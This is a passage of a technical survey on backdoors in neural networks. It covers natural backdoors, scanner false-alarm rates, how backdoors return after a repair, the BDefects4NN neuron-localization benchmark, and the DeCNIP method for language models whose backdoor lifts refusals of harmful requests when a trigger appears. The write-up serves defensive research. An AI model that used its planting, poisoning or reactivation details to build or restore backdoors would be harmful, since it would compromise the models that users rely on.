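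For the ABS paper, Liu and colleagues trained 20 clean models of each CIFAR-10 architecture. In two of the four architectures, the most vulnerable clean model had a "trigger" that subverted 80 percent of test inputs. Some of these patterns looked like antlers and made the network classify images as deer. Most deer pictures in CIFAR-10 show antlers, so some networks had learned to treat antlers as nearly conclusive evidence of a deer. Only two of the 20 clean VGG models reached 80 percent, and most stayed below 65 percent. The models differed only in their starting weights and in which 90 percent of the data they were trained on, so how heavily a network relies on such a feature seems to depend on chance.

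The team then scanned 30 models from a public collection without knowing whether any had a backdoor. Fifteen sorted faces into eight age groups, and the other fifteen sorted them into two genders. A reconstructed trigger sent 88.1 percent of 1,000 test images to the group "25 to 32" in one age model, and another sent 85.9 percent to "female" in one gender model.

Of these two scores, the age model's is more suspicious. The median age model scored 26 percent and the second highest 57, while the median gender model scored 71 percent and the second highest 83. The Neural Cleanse anomaly index, applied to the scores, is about 6.0 for the top age model and 1.7 for the top gender model, against a cut-off of 2. Two other age models, at 55 and 57 percent, would also exceed the cut-off. Gender models also start from a higher baseline, because a pattern with no effect leaves every woman classified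 as female. If half of the test images showed women, a score of 86 percent would mean the pattern changed the answer for 72 percent of the men.

Liu and colleagues called the age model "fairly suspicious, or at least faulty". Its accuracy was 71.2 percent, compared with an average of 75.3 percent for the others. Nobody knows whether either model has a backdoor, so the scan can't show whether ABS was right.

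### How common natural backdoors are

Researchers call a weakness of this kind a natural backdoor. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its effect, whether or not anyone tampered with the data or the training. The model must be accurate on ordinary inputs, one fixed transformation must make the model give most inputs the target label, and a person must still give the altered inputs their original labels.

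A search of 56 ordinary models found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. In a standard VGG-16, a patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, under 1 percent of the picture, sent 94 percent of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images to one class. Adding the word "tomatoes" flipped a film-review model's verdict on 90 percent of test reviews.

The total of 315 depends on a generous definition of a natural backdoor. Tao and colleagues accepted any trigger no larger than the one in the corresponding planted attack, and one of those attacks replaces half of the picture with part of another image. Unsurprisingly, such a large change worked on almost 100 percent of CIFAR-10 images. But small patches also worked on 88 percent on average, so natural backdoors are common even under a stricter definition. Subtle warping of the image worked on only 32 percent.

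The main cause seems to be the training data. Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 models and tried them on five others with different architectures. Most still worked more than 70 percent of the time, which suggests that the networks all learned the same shortcuts from the same pictures rather than each developing its own accidental weakness.

Natural backdoors are also harder to remove than planted ones. Wang and colleagues' training method, which resets neurons that are almost always active, nearly eliminated planted backdoors. On four cleanly trained networks, natural triggers worked on 54 to 88 percent of images, and the same method only reduced this to 34 to 57 percent. Tao and colleagues found that Fine-Pruning and ANP hardly removed natural backdoors. Both methods try to preserve the neurons that ordinary classification needs, and a natural backdoor works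 through those neurons.

Retraining a network to resist reconstructed patch triggers helped more. In one model, it cut the success rate of natural patches from 95 to 27 percent and lowered clean accuracy from 93.1 to 91.0 percent. The half-picture trigger still worked every time.

### Whether to count them as hits

Tao and colleagues argue that natural backdoors are as dangerous as planted ones, because an attacker can exploit either. But in the EX-RAY paper, Liu and colleagues argue that a scanner should report the two differently. They say that a user should discard a model somebody has tampered with, but that similar classes make some natural backdoors inevitable, and the model's creator isn't to blame for those. A natural backdoor may also need a different remedy, such as better training data.

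An auditor looking for tampering should not count natural backdoors as hits. If all 56 ordinary models contain at least one, a scanner that found and counted them all would flag every model and could not tell which had been tampered with. The auditor should still report them separately, because a sign classifier that a small patch can fool is unsafe whether or not anyone tampered with it. The distinction matters even more for localization, because the neurons behind a natural backdoor recognise ordinary features such as antlers, and deleting them damages the model.

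### How much a positive result is worth

False alarms matter most when backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1 model in 100 has a backdoor, and that a scanner catches 95 percent of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5 percent of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, it flags 95 of the 100 backdoored ones and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. The share of flagged models that have a backdoor is

$$\frac{95}{95+495} \approx 16\%.$$

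The same scanner looks far better in a typical experiment, where about half of the models are backdoored.

| Share of models with a backdoor | Share of flagged models with a backdoor |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Real scanners can do worse. If 1 in 100 models were backdoored, only about 2 percent of ABS's alarms would be correct, given its error rates on patch triggers in the second TrojAI round. Adding EX-RAY cut false alarms from 218 to 19 out of 552 clean models, but it also cut the number of backdoored models caught from 254 to 198 out of 276. At the same base rate, about 17 percent of the combined scanner's alarms would be correct.

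At this base rate, a scanner that catches 95 percent of backdoors can wrongly flag only about one clean model in 940 if nine in ten of its alarms are to be correct. Most evaluations test too few clean models to establish such a low rate. The original ABS evaluation used 144, and even zero false alarms on that many would be compatible with a false-alarm rate of 2 percent.

A positive result from a second scanner with the same error rates would raise the probability from 16 percent to 78 percent if the two scanners' errors were independent. But the antlers would probably cause the same error in both. The auditor therefore learns more from checks that test for different explanations.

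### Four checks on a suspect

The table shows what an auditor can typically expect when she checks a reconstructed trigger and the neurons behind it.

| Where the trigger comes from | Works on fresh inputs? | Appears in real images of the target class? | Suspects matter more than random neurons? | Clean accuracy survives their removal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to a few images | No | – | – | – |
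| A strong ordinary feature | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, at least for that class |
| A backdoor in a few dedicated neurons | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| A backdoor in neurons that also do normal work | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| A backdoor spread over many neurons | Yes | No | Barely | Usually |

The auditor tests the trigger on fresh images, which weren't used to construct it and don't already belong to the target class. The test needs enough images because a scanner searches for many triggers. A model with 25 classes has 600 pairs of an original and a target class. If the search produced a meaningless pattern for each pair, and each pattern worked on half of all images, about 150 of them would pass a test on two fresh images. With 20 images, the chance that even one would pass is less than one in a thousand. This check doesn't eliminate strong ordinary features such as antlers, which also work on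 fresh images.

**Real images of the target class.** In their discussion of the antlers, Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether the reconstructed trigger appears in clean images of the target class. Sometimes looking at the pictures is enough. EX-RAY makes the comparison inside the network. Let *g* be the part of the network up to some layer and *h* the rest. For an image $x_v$ of the original class *V* and an image $x_t$ of the target class *T*, it searches for the smallest mask *M* over the neurons such that

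$$h\big(g(x_v)(1-M) + g(x_t)M\big) = T \quad\text{and}\quad h\big(g(x_t)(1-M) + g(x_v)M\big) = V.$$

Swapping the activations of the masked neurons must therefore swap the two answers. EX-RAY computes one mask, $M_1$, from clean images of the two classes, and another, $M_2$, from images of *V* with and without the trigger. It calls the trigger natural if the masks overlap enough:

$$\sum \min(M_1, M_2) > \beta \,\min\Big(\sum M_1, \sum M_2\Big),$$

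where β is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the smaller mask adds up to 8 and the overlap to 6, for instance, the overlap is 75 percent.

The swap has to work in both directions because a trigger can change the answer either by adding features of *T* or by suppressing features of *V*. In one clean model, the trigger closely resembled the symbol on the target sign, yet masks computed in only one direction shared just one neuron, while the two-way masks overlapped heavily. The method can still rule out a real backdoor if its trigger resembles the target class. It lost 56 detections in the second TrojAI round, so such mistakes are not rare.

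The auditor sets the suspect neurons to zero and measures how often the trigger still works. She repeats this with many random groups of the same size from the same layer. If removing ten suspects cuts attack success from 98 to 12 percent, and removing any of 200 random groups leaves it at 90 percent or higher, the suspects clearly matter to the attack. She should remove the suspects together before trying them one by one, because removing one of two redundant neurons may change nothing.

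Heavy pruning and retraining can weaken a backdoor whichever neurons they affect, so selected neurons need to be compared with random groups. In one experiment with their 2026 repair method, *CL-Guard*, Xiao, Huang and colleagues replaced the selected neurons with random ones. The repair worked less well, but they acknowledge that the random version may also help remove a network's backdoor.

A clear result at this stage does not rule out a natural backdoor, because removing the antler neurons would also stop the antler trigger from working, while removing random neurons would not.

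**Clean accuracy.** The last check can identify the antler neurons as an ordinary feature if the auditor measures accuracy on the target class separately. If removing them lowers accuracy on deer from 95 to 65 percent and leaves the other classes unchanged, overall accuracy falls by 3 points in a network with ten equally common classes, but by only 0.15 points in one with 200. Lower accuracy on the target class doesn't prove that the neurons are ordinary, because a planted backdoor can share neurons with normal classification. In that case the auditor has to rely on the second check.

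### Why a low attack success rate does not prove removal

Part of a backdoor may remain even if the trigger stops working after an auditor prunes the suspect neurons. Auditors usually test with a reconstructed trigger, and the real one may still work, as happened with a face recogniser in the Neural Cleanse experiments. Even with the real trigger, attack success measures only which label scores highest, not by how much.

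In the made-up sign reader, removing neuron C lowered the margin in favour of "speed limit" on the triggered stop sign from +2.8 to −9.2. Suppose that a repair instead lowers C's weight from 6 to 4.5. The margin is then −0.2, so the network answers "stop" and the attack fails, as it does when C is removed. But any later training that raises the weight from 4.5 to above 4.6 brings the backdoor back.

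Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* that real repairs often resemble the second one. They repaired backdoored image classifiers with five methods, including ANP, and then briefly retrained them on a small set of images, a few of which had the trigger. Attack success was very low after the repairs, but the retraining raised it by about 82 percentage points on average in networks repaired with ANP and by 85 in those repaired with FST, a fine-tuning method.

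Two comparisons show that the networks were recovering an old behaviour rather than learning a new one. Attack success stayed low after the same retraining both in networks that had never had a backdoor and in backdoored networks that the team had repaired by training on the real trigger with correct labels. On CIFAR-10 with 5 percent poisoning, attack success in the second group rose only from 1.3 to 2.2 percent. Min and colleagues also reactivated backdoors in repaired networks without changing their weights.

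The retraining data contained the trigger, so these experiments do not show that a backdoor returns when a user trains on clean data. They matter to anyone who adapts a repaired model using data from the web or customers, because a few poisoned examples in that data could restore the backdoor.

### Repairs meant to last

Min and colleagues explain the relapse by mixing the weights of the backdoored network, $W_0$, with those of the repaired one, $W_1$:

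$$W(t) = (1-t)\,W_0 + t\,W_1.$$

After an ordinary repair, attack success exceeded 20 percent once the backdoored network made up more than half of the mixture. After the repair with the real trigger, attack success was still at or below 2 percent at that point, and the backdoor began to return only when the backdoored network made up over 80 percent. The ordinary repairs had left the network too close to its backdoored starting point.

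Their own defence, Path-Aware Minimization, is meant to move the network further from the backdoored one. At each training step, it computes the correction for a network slightly closer to the backdoored one and applies it to the current network. It trains on clean images and images with reconstructed triggers, all correctly labelled. The table shows averages over three or four attacks, with 5 percent of the training data poisoned.

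| Data and network | Attack success before repair | After repair | After repair and retraining | Clean accuracy before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 99.1% | 2.2% | 4.6% | 94.6%, 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 99.4% | 1.2% | 5.0% | 94.1%, 92.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 97.3% | 0.2% | 1.0% | 78.8%, 75.6% |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-18 | 98.6% | 1.6% | 7.5% | 73.1%, 68.2% |

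The repair lasts much better than the others, but it lowers accuracy on TinyImageNet by almost five points. It also depends on reconstructed triggers, and Min and colleagues found that these do not capture everything the network learned about the real trigger.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* looks for traces of the backdoor in the weights by comparing the changes that fine-tuning made in a backdoored model with those in a clean reference model. Most of the main directions of change differed by less than 30 degrees between the two models, but one differed by more than 70. Deleting that direction reduced attack success to almost zero. Keeping only that direction also left attack success low, so the backdoor needed the ordinary directions as well.

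After Fine-Pruning, ANP, CLP or clean fine-tuning, at least 93 percent of the squared weight change along the suspicious directions remained. The paper's own method, OrthoPurify, left at most 17 percent. This measure favours OrthoPurify because it was designed to delete those directions, but it shows that the other defences barely altered them.

CL-Guard does not need to identify the backdoor neurons. It scores how much each neuron contributes to correct answers on clean images, then selects 60 percent of the neurons, chosen to preserve accuracy. Backdoor neurons should rarely enter this initial set because they are expected to contribute little to clean answers. CL-Guard trains the network with the other neurons masked, then gradually brings back more weights while two versions of the network, which share their inner layers, learn from each other.

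Using a tenth of the clean training data, CL-Guard reduced the average attack success rate to 2.6 percent over eleven attacks on CIFAR-10, compared with 5.8 percent for the next best method and 81 percent for ANP. Clean accuracy stayed at 92.5 percent. On TinyImageNet, CL-Guard reduced the average attack success rate to 2.1 percent over nine attacks, compared with 26 percent for the best competing method. However, its clean accuracy there fell from about 57 to 52.5 percent.

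Xiao and colleagues say that the design prevents reactivation, but their main experiments measure attack success immediately after the repair. In tests by Min and colleagues, networks repaired with ANP or FST also seemed safe at that point.

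## How well the methods do when the compromised neurons are known

An auditor who stops an attack by pruning can't be sure that she removed the right neurons. To check directly, she would need a network whose compromised neurons are already known. Xiao and colleagues built 1,654 such networks for BDefects4NN. On the CIFAR-10 networks, the six methods they tested scored 17.64 percent on average, where 100 percent means a perfect list of the compromised neurons.

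### Planting a backdoor in chosen neurons

Ordinary poisoning lets training change every weight, so the backdoor could end up anywhere. Xiao and colleagues instead started from a clean network, chose a set of neurons, and trained only those neurons and the final classification layer on poisoned data. They did this for three attacks: a patch trigger, a blended trigger, and TrojanNN, which designs its trigger to excite particular neurons as strongly as possible. The fourth attack, SRA, trains a small separate network to recognise the trigger, replaces the chosen neurons with it, and cuts its connections to the rest of the model.

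To choose the sets, they ranked the neurons in each layer by their contribution to the output *F* on clean images of the target class:

$$c = |F(x) - F(x;\, a \leftarrow 0)| \approx \left| a\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial a} \right|.$$

A neuron's importance score estimates how much the output would change if its activation were zero. The neuron sets came from successive parts of the ranking by this score, so some contained a layer's most important neurons and others its least important. "Narrow" sets had one or two neurons in each layer, while "small", "middle" and "large" sets had 5, 10 and 20 percent of each layer.

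That gave 55 sets for each combination of attack, dataset and architecture. The datasets were CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CIFAR-100, and the architectures were VGG-13, VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-34. Of the 2,640 resulting networks, Xiao and colleagues kept the ones in which masking the chosen neurons (setting their outputs to zero) lowered attack success by more than 50 percentage points, which was about 63 percent of them. In the others, the chosen neurons may not have learned the backdoor, or the final layer may have learned to recognise the trigger from neurons that training had not changed.

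In the networks that passed, masking the set lowered attack success by 89 points on average and clean accuracy by 10. The backdoors worked on 99 percent of triggered images, but many would have been easy to notice because the networks did poorly on clean images. Their clean accuracy was 7 points lower on average than that of clean networks, and much lower with large sets. The VGG-16 models trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 91 percent with narrow sets and 59 percent with large ones.

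Each network comes with a list of its planted neurons, their contributions to the backdoor and a set of triggered test images. The full collection is about 100 gigabytes, but BDefects4NN's *Database Organization* page has a direct download for only one of the 48 combinations, patch triggers in ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Readers have to request the rest by email.

### Scoring a list of suspects

Xiao and colleagues compare the planted set *S* with the flagged set *L* by a weighted Jaccard index:

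$$\text{WJI} = \frac{|S| \sum_{i \in S \cap L} r_i}{|S \cup L|}.$$

Here $r_i$ is neuron *i*'s share of the planted set's total contribution on triggered images, so the shares add up to 1. The denominator counts every neuron on either list, so each false alarm lowers the score.

Suppose there are 10 planted neurons of equal weight and a method flags 10 neurons, 5 of them correctly. The correct ones have a total weight of 0.5, and there are 15 different neurons among the planted and flagged ones, so the score is 10 × 0.5 / 15 = 5/15, or 33 percent. If the same five neurons accounted for 80 percent of the contribution, the score would be 53 percent, and if they accounted for 20 percent, it would be 13 percent.

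The index also gives some credit for guessing. If the planted set makes up a share *f* of every layer and a method flags the same number of neurons at random, it catches about a share *f* of the set and scores about

$$\frac{f}{2-f}.$$

This comes to 2.6 percent for small sets, 5.3 for middle ones and 11.1 for large ones.

### Scores on CIFAR-10

Four of the six methods are familiar. Fine-Pruning flags neurons that barely activate on clean images, and Neural Cleanse flags neurons that respond to a reconstructed trigger. ANP flags neurons that are sensitive to changes in their weights, and CLP flags those whose weights could amplify a small change most. The other two come from software engineering. Deepmufl makes many small alterations to a network and checks how each affects the test results. SLICER, which Xiao and colleagues wrote for the comparison, flags neurons that contribute little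 to clean predictions.

The table shows the average index over the four architectures, in percent. The last row is the estimate for random guessing.

| Method | Narrow | Small | Middle | Large | Average | Time per network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLP | 81.8 | 39.1 | 27.5 | 18.8 | 41.8 | 6 s |
| ANP | 34.3 | 39.1 | 36.7 | 34.2 | 36.1 | 389 s |
| SLICER | 4.6 | 11.4 | 17.2 | 16.7 | 12.5 | 2,474 s |
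| Deepmufl | 4.4 | 3.2 | 7.7 | 13.6 | 7.2 | 22,830 s |
| Neural Cleanse | 12.2 | 3.9 | 2.4 | 5.3 | 6.0 | 716 s |
| Fine-Pruning | 0.1 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 10 s |
| Random guessing | under 2 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 11.1 | about 5 | – |

CLP does very well when the backdoor is in one or two neurons per layer. If all planted neurons counted equally, a score of 81.8 would mean that about 90 percent of the flagged neurons were planted. For large sets, the figure would be about 32 percent, compared with 20 percent for guessing. A likely reason is that a single neuron needs unusually large weights to pass the backdoor on to the next layer. In a large VGG-16 set, more than 800 neurons pass it on together, so each can have ordinary weights.

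ANP's score hardly depends on the size of the set, perhaps because it perturbs all the neurons together. ANP is therefore the safer choice for an auditor who doesn't know how concentrated the backdoor is, although it takes about 65 times as long as CLP.

Xiao and colleagues observe that deepmufl and SLICER tend to improve as the set grows. For deepmufl, random guessing would produce most of the same improvement. The method took more than six hours per network and scored only 2.5 points above random guessing on large sets.

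Scores also depend on the type of attack and the architecture. On narrow sets in ResNet-18, SLICER scored 30 points higher against SRA than against the patch trigger. This makes sense because SRA disconnects the planted neurons from normal predictions, and SLICER looks for neurons that contribute little to those predictions. ANP scored about 22 points lower against SRA than against the patch trigger, averaged over the four set sizes. On average, the methods scored 2.2 times as high on the VGG networks as on the ResNets. Xiao and colleagues suspect that the ResNets' skip connections, which carry a layer's input around the layer, make the planted neurons harder to spot.

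### Other triggers, lane markings and a language model

Xiao and colleagues planted three more backdoors in VGG-13. Invisible and DFST use less visible triggers, and SIG poisons images without changing their labels. On narrow sets, CLP scored between 73 and 77 percent against all three. On large sets, it scored 8 percent against Invisible and 4 percent against SIG, both worse than random guessing, and 14 percent against DFST. ANP scored 44 percent against Invisible, 19 percent against DFST and 30 percent against SIG on the same large sets.

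Two more architectures gave lower scores. In MobileNetV2, CLP fell from 42 percent on narrow sets to 7 on large ones, again worse than guessing, while ANP fell from 34 to 19. In WideResNet-16-4, CLP fell from 46 to 19, and ANP never exceeded 16. Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse stayed below 4 percent throughout. Averaged over the four set sizes, CLP and ANP beat the other four methods in all five of these tests, but ANP scored higher than CLP in every one except WideResNet-16-4. These results only partly support Xiao and colleagues' conclusion that the relative order of the methods holds up.

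They also planted a backdoor in LaneATT, a system that finds lane markings for self-driving cars, with two traffic cones as the trigger. On clean images, its predicted direction of travel was off by 0.6 degrees on average, and with the cones in view it was off by 24.8 degrees. They tested only Fine-Pruning, because the other methods didn't directly apply to a model without classes. It scored 4.1 percent, and pruning the neurons it flagged reduced the error by 8.5 degrees.

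The language model was ChatGLM, which has 6 billion parameters. The team trained it to label any film review containing the word "cf" as negative, and planted this backdoor in a random tenth of the neurons in every attention layer, the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in the text. Fine-Pruning scored 0.26 percent, and pruning the neurons it flagged left attack success at 99.6 percent. Fine-tuning the flagged neurons left the model unable to classify reviews.

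This experiment is weak evidence about language models because Fine-Pruning examined only the last of ChatGLM's 28 attention layers. If every layer carried an equal share of the backdoor, a perfect list of that layer's compromised neurons would score about 4 percent, and a random list would score about 0.3 percent.

### Removing exactly the right neurons

Xiao and colleagues pruned the neurons that each method flagged. In their results, the row labelled PFL, for "perfect fault localization", shows the effect of pruning exactly the planted neurons. The table averages the CIFAR-10 results over the four architectures. Each cell gives the drop in attack success, then the drop in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

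| Size of planted set | Planted neurons (PFL) | Neurons flagged by ANP | Neurons flagged by CLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 95, 0 | 80, 9 | 95, 0 |
| Small | 84, 13 | 93, 5 | 79, 17 |
| Middle | 91, 24 | 89, 15 | 59, 46 |
| Large | 95, 46 | 78, 35 | 27, 54 |

Even with a perfect list of the compromised neurons, pruning the large sets lowered clean accuracy by between 38 points (in VGG-13) and 51 points (in ResNet-34). Many of the planted neurons were already in use in the trained network before the backdoor was added, and most retained some of their normal function after the backdoor training. An auditor who finds such neurons should retrain them. When Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the planted neurons on 5 percent of the clean training data, attack success fell by 90 to 95 points and clean accuracy rose by 1 to 2.

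Accuracy probably rose because planting the backdoor had lowered it. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, found a similar effect in BackdoorBench. For three of its sixteen attacks, the learning rate never drops during training, so the backdoored models start with low clean accuracy and fine-tuning appears to improve them. To separate this effect from the repair, they applied the same defences to twins, models trained in the same way but with at most ten poisoned images, too few to install the backdoor. For one of the three attacks, defences based on fine-tuning raised the twins' accuracy by 1.8 points with the original learning rate, but lowered it by 0.8 points when the learning rate dropped during training as usual.

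BDefects4NN has no such counterparts. Pruning the same fifth of every layer in the clean network that each backdoored one came from would show how much of the 46-point loss is unrelated to the backdoor.

Xiao and colleagues argue that accurate localization leads to better repairs, and the overall ranking of the methods supports this. Fine-tuning the neurons flagged by CLP or ANP cut attack success by 90 and 86 points on average, compared with 4 for Neural Cleanse and 2 for Fine-Pruning. The results on large sets fit the claim less well. CLP's list was only moderately better than a random one there, yet fine-tuning the neurons on it still cut attack success by 83 points. Fine-tuning the same number of randomly chosen neurons would show whether the choice mattered, but the paper doesn't report that comparison.

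### Which way the scores are biased

Every method except the two confined to a single layer had to report exactly as many neurons in each layer as the researchers had planted there. An auditor wouldn't know these numbers, so the scores are mostly higher than she would get in practice. If the planted set is 5 percent of each layer and she flags 20 percent, she scores only 25 percent even if she catches every planted neuron. With its usual cut-off of three standard deviations, CLP can't flag more than a tenth of a layer, so it would have missed at least half of every large set.

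The rule can occasionally lower a score too. A method that flags only five of ten equally weighted neurons, all correctly, would score 50 percent. If it had to add five wrong guesses, it would score 33 percent.

ANP has a similar advantage in BackdoorBench, which uses attack success on the test set to choose ANP's pruning threshold. When Xu, Xu and Zhu used a rule that did not depend on attack success, ANP lowered the accuracy of a matching, never-poisoned network by 6.4 points instead of 2.5.

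Fine-Pruning and Neural Cleanse examined only the second-to-last layer, so their scores understate how well they rank neurons. Suppose ten layers each contain one planted neuron of equal weight. A method that flags the right neuron in one layer and none in the others scores 10 percent, although removing that neuron might stop the attack. Something similar happened with narrow sets in VGG-13, where Neural Cleanse scored only 21 percent, but pruning the neurons it flagged cut attack success by 85 points.

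Fine-Pruning examined the same layer of the same networks, scored zero and left the attack intact, so the restriction doesn't explain its failure. The way the researchers chose which neurons to compromise might explain it. Fine-Pruning looks for idle neurons, but BDefects4NN placed backdoors in neurons of every rank, including the busiest. Training that was free to use any neuron might have favoured idle ones, so the benchmark may understate how well Fine-Pruning's criterion works against ordinary poisoning.

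Confining each backdoor to a chosen set of neurons probably makes the scores too high overall, because most of the methods assume that a backdoor is concentrated, and confining it guarantees that it is. Xiao and colleagues confined the backdoors because all of a network's neurons may pick up some of the backdoor when an attacker poisons the training of the whole network. They compared an ordinarily poisoned VGG-13 with confined versions and found similar relative changes in activations and Lipschitz constants. This is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison covers only one architecture and one attack. CLP's 82 percent on narrow sets is the score least likely to carry over to ordinary backdoors.

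It is also uncertain whether the planted sets include every neuron that matters to the backdoor. On GTSRB, masking all the *other* neurons lowered attack success by 71 points on average for the three attacks that poison training data. Xiao and colleagues point out that it also lowered clean accuracy by 91 points. With more than 80 percent of its neurons masked, a network can hardly recognise anything, including the trigger. That is a reasonable explanation for the drop in attack success, but it means the test can't show whether some of the other neurons help to carry the backdoor.

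The pruning results suggest that some of the neurons the benchmark counts as false alarms do contribute to the backdoor. On small sets, ANP flagged as many neurons as the researchers had planted, and its score of 39 percent implies that over 40 percent of the flagged neurons were wrong if all the planted neurons had equal weight. Yet pruning the flagged neurons cut attack success by 93 points, while pruning the planted set cut it by 84. ANP's correct neurons were only part of the planted set, so the extra reduction presumably came from the supposed false alarms. Another possibility is that pruning the whole planted set damaged the networks so much that they gave the target label to some images by default. If the benchmark's labels miss some compromised neurons, its scores are too low, especially ANP's.

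### Tests since BDefects4NN

Researchers still lack an agreed way to compare backdoor defences. *SoK* (Abad et al., 2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defences published since 2018 and found that their evaluation methods differed too much for fair comparison. BDefects4NN still seems to be the only large collection of image classifiers with labelled backdoor neurons.

Iwahana and colleagues tested localization on ordinarily poisoned networks, which avoids the artificial concentration. The compromised neurons in such networks are unknown, so they used the neurons in the last hidden layer with the largest trigger-activated change as the reference. They measured how many of these neurons each method ranked near the top. Their own ranking, based on the smallest shift to the target label, agreed best with this reference.

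But agreement with the trigger did not make the ranking a good guide to pruning. On CIFAR-10, pruning by the ranking left an average attack success of 46 percent, while using the same shift to fine-tune the network left 2.4 percent. A neuron can respond strongly to the trigger without being the right one to remove, like neuron B in the made-up sign reader. With the patch trigger on GTSRB, pruning cut attack success to 0.3 percent, but later fine-tuning on clean data brought it back to 98.8 percent. The fine-tuning images did not contain the trigger, so the backdoor must have survived the pruning in some form.

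Their comparison of repairs also reverses the order found in BDefects4NN. On CIFAR-10, Fine-Pruning left an average attack success of 20 percent, CLP 29 percent and ANP 49 percent. The comparison is tilted in its favour because Fine-Pruning included 50 rounds of fine-tuning, while the other two methods only pruned. CLP's average also includes a network with an image-warping trigger that pruning made useless. Its clean accuracy was 10 percent afterwards, and it gave every triggered image the target label. Still, the method with the best localization score may not produce the safest model.

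*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SHARPEN, a newer localization method. It estimates how much each neuron contributes to the output on a triggered image, in both the backdoored model and a clean one. It then flags the neurons whose contributions differ most and searches for new weights for them. Its repair score was up to 10.56 percent better than the best competing method's. But auditors rarely have a trusted clean model and a triggered image. An auditor who had both would already know that the suspect model had a backdoor, and could often use the clean one instead.

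For language models, *MIB* (2025) compares localization methods by how faithfully the parts they select reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. The best methods for finding circuits, the groups of connected components that carry out a task, were attribution methods, which estimate each component's effect on the output, and methods that learn a mask over the components. The same approach could help with backdoors, although the benchmark wasn't built for them. It would count a neuron that helps produce the backdoor behaviour as a correct find even if nobody had listed that neuron as compromised.

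## Finding backdoor neurons in language models

Most of the methods so far rely on two properties of image classifiers. Pixels take continuous values, so an auditor can adjust a candidate trigger in small steps, and she can go through the possible target labels one at a time. She can do neither with a language model. It reads tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and no token lies halfway between "cat" and "car". With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion possible three-token triggers.

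The output is open-ended too, so nobody can list every behaviour an attacker might want. The eight test backdoors in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) made models switch to French or German, describe something positive or negative, repeat a fixed sentence, or write in capitals or lower case. Researchers often need a second model to judge whether a response counts as a successful attack.

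The neurons themselves are similar to those in image networks. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, describe a neuron in a feed-forward block as a pair of weight vectors, a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. For an input *x*, the neuron's activation and the block's output are

$$s_j = \sigma(k_j^\top x), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j s_j v_j,$$

where σ is the activation function. The block adds its output to the residual stream, the running vector at each token position to which every layer contributes. The key determines what the neuron responds to, and the value determines what it writes. Because a model represents more features than it has neurons, one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, and removing it for its part in a backdoor may damage something else.

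Early work looked at components larger than single neurons. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models* (2023) examined whole modules and found that the feed-forward blocks mattered most. In *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*, Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2025) tried six ways of pruning attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention layer. None required the trigger. Gradient-based pruning worked best against sentence-structure triggers, while two other strategies held up better against writing-style triggers.

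### How DeCNIP looks for a trigger

DeCNIP works on individual neurons in models that generate text. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested it only on backdoors where the model refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains the trigger.

They first compared two backdoored models' internal activations on harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the trigger. In the first layer, the trigger made little difference. In the middle layers, it moved the activations for harmful requests towards those for harmless ones. DeCNIP therefore searches for tokens that make the model treat a harmful request as a harmless one. The idea comes from internal activations, but the search compares only the model's outputs. It looks for the token sequence *m* that minimises

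$$\sum_{x,\,y} \text{CrossEntropy}\big(L(m \oplus x),\, L(y)\big),$$

where *x* is a harmful request, *y* a harmless one, *L* the model's output distribution, and ⊕ puts *m* in front of the request. The search starts from a neutral sequence of three tokens. In each round, gradients suggest replacements, and the algorithm keeps the single replacement that lowers the loss most.

DeCNIP accepts a sequence if its attack success rate exceeds 90 percent of the original trigger's. This rule works in an experiment, but an auditor could not apply it because she wouldn't know the original trigger or its success rate, so she would have to choose a fixed cut-off.

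### From a trigger to a list of neurons

DeCNIP then runs the model on harmless requests, harmful requests, and harmful requests with the triggers it found, and averages each neuron's activation over each group. It takes the midpoint of the first two averages as the neuron's normal value, $A_{\text{normal}}$, and compares it with the third, $A_{\text{trig}}$. If both are positive, it flags the neuron when

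$$A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}} > \eta \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{A_{\text{trig}} - A_{\text{normal}}}{A_{\text{normal}}} > \lambda.$$

In the parts of the block without an activation function, it also flags a neuron whose average changes sign and moves by more than η. Li and colleagues set η between 1 and 1.5 and λ to 0.25 or 0.5, depending on the model.

This rule uses the second definition of a compromised neuron, one that responds strongly to the trigger, but replaces the real trigger with a reconstructed one. An example with invented numbers, using η = 1.5 and λ = 0.25, shows two weaknesses of the rule.

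| What the neuron does | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful with trigger | Normal value | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responds to the trigger | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| Responds to harmful topics | 1 | 7 | 7 | 4 | Yes |
| Supports refusal, and the trigger silences it | 1 | 7 | 1 | 4 | No |

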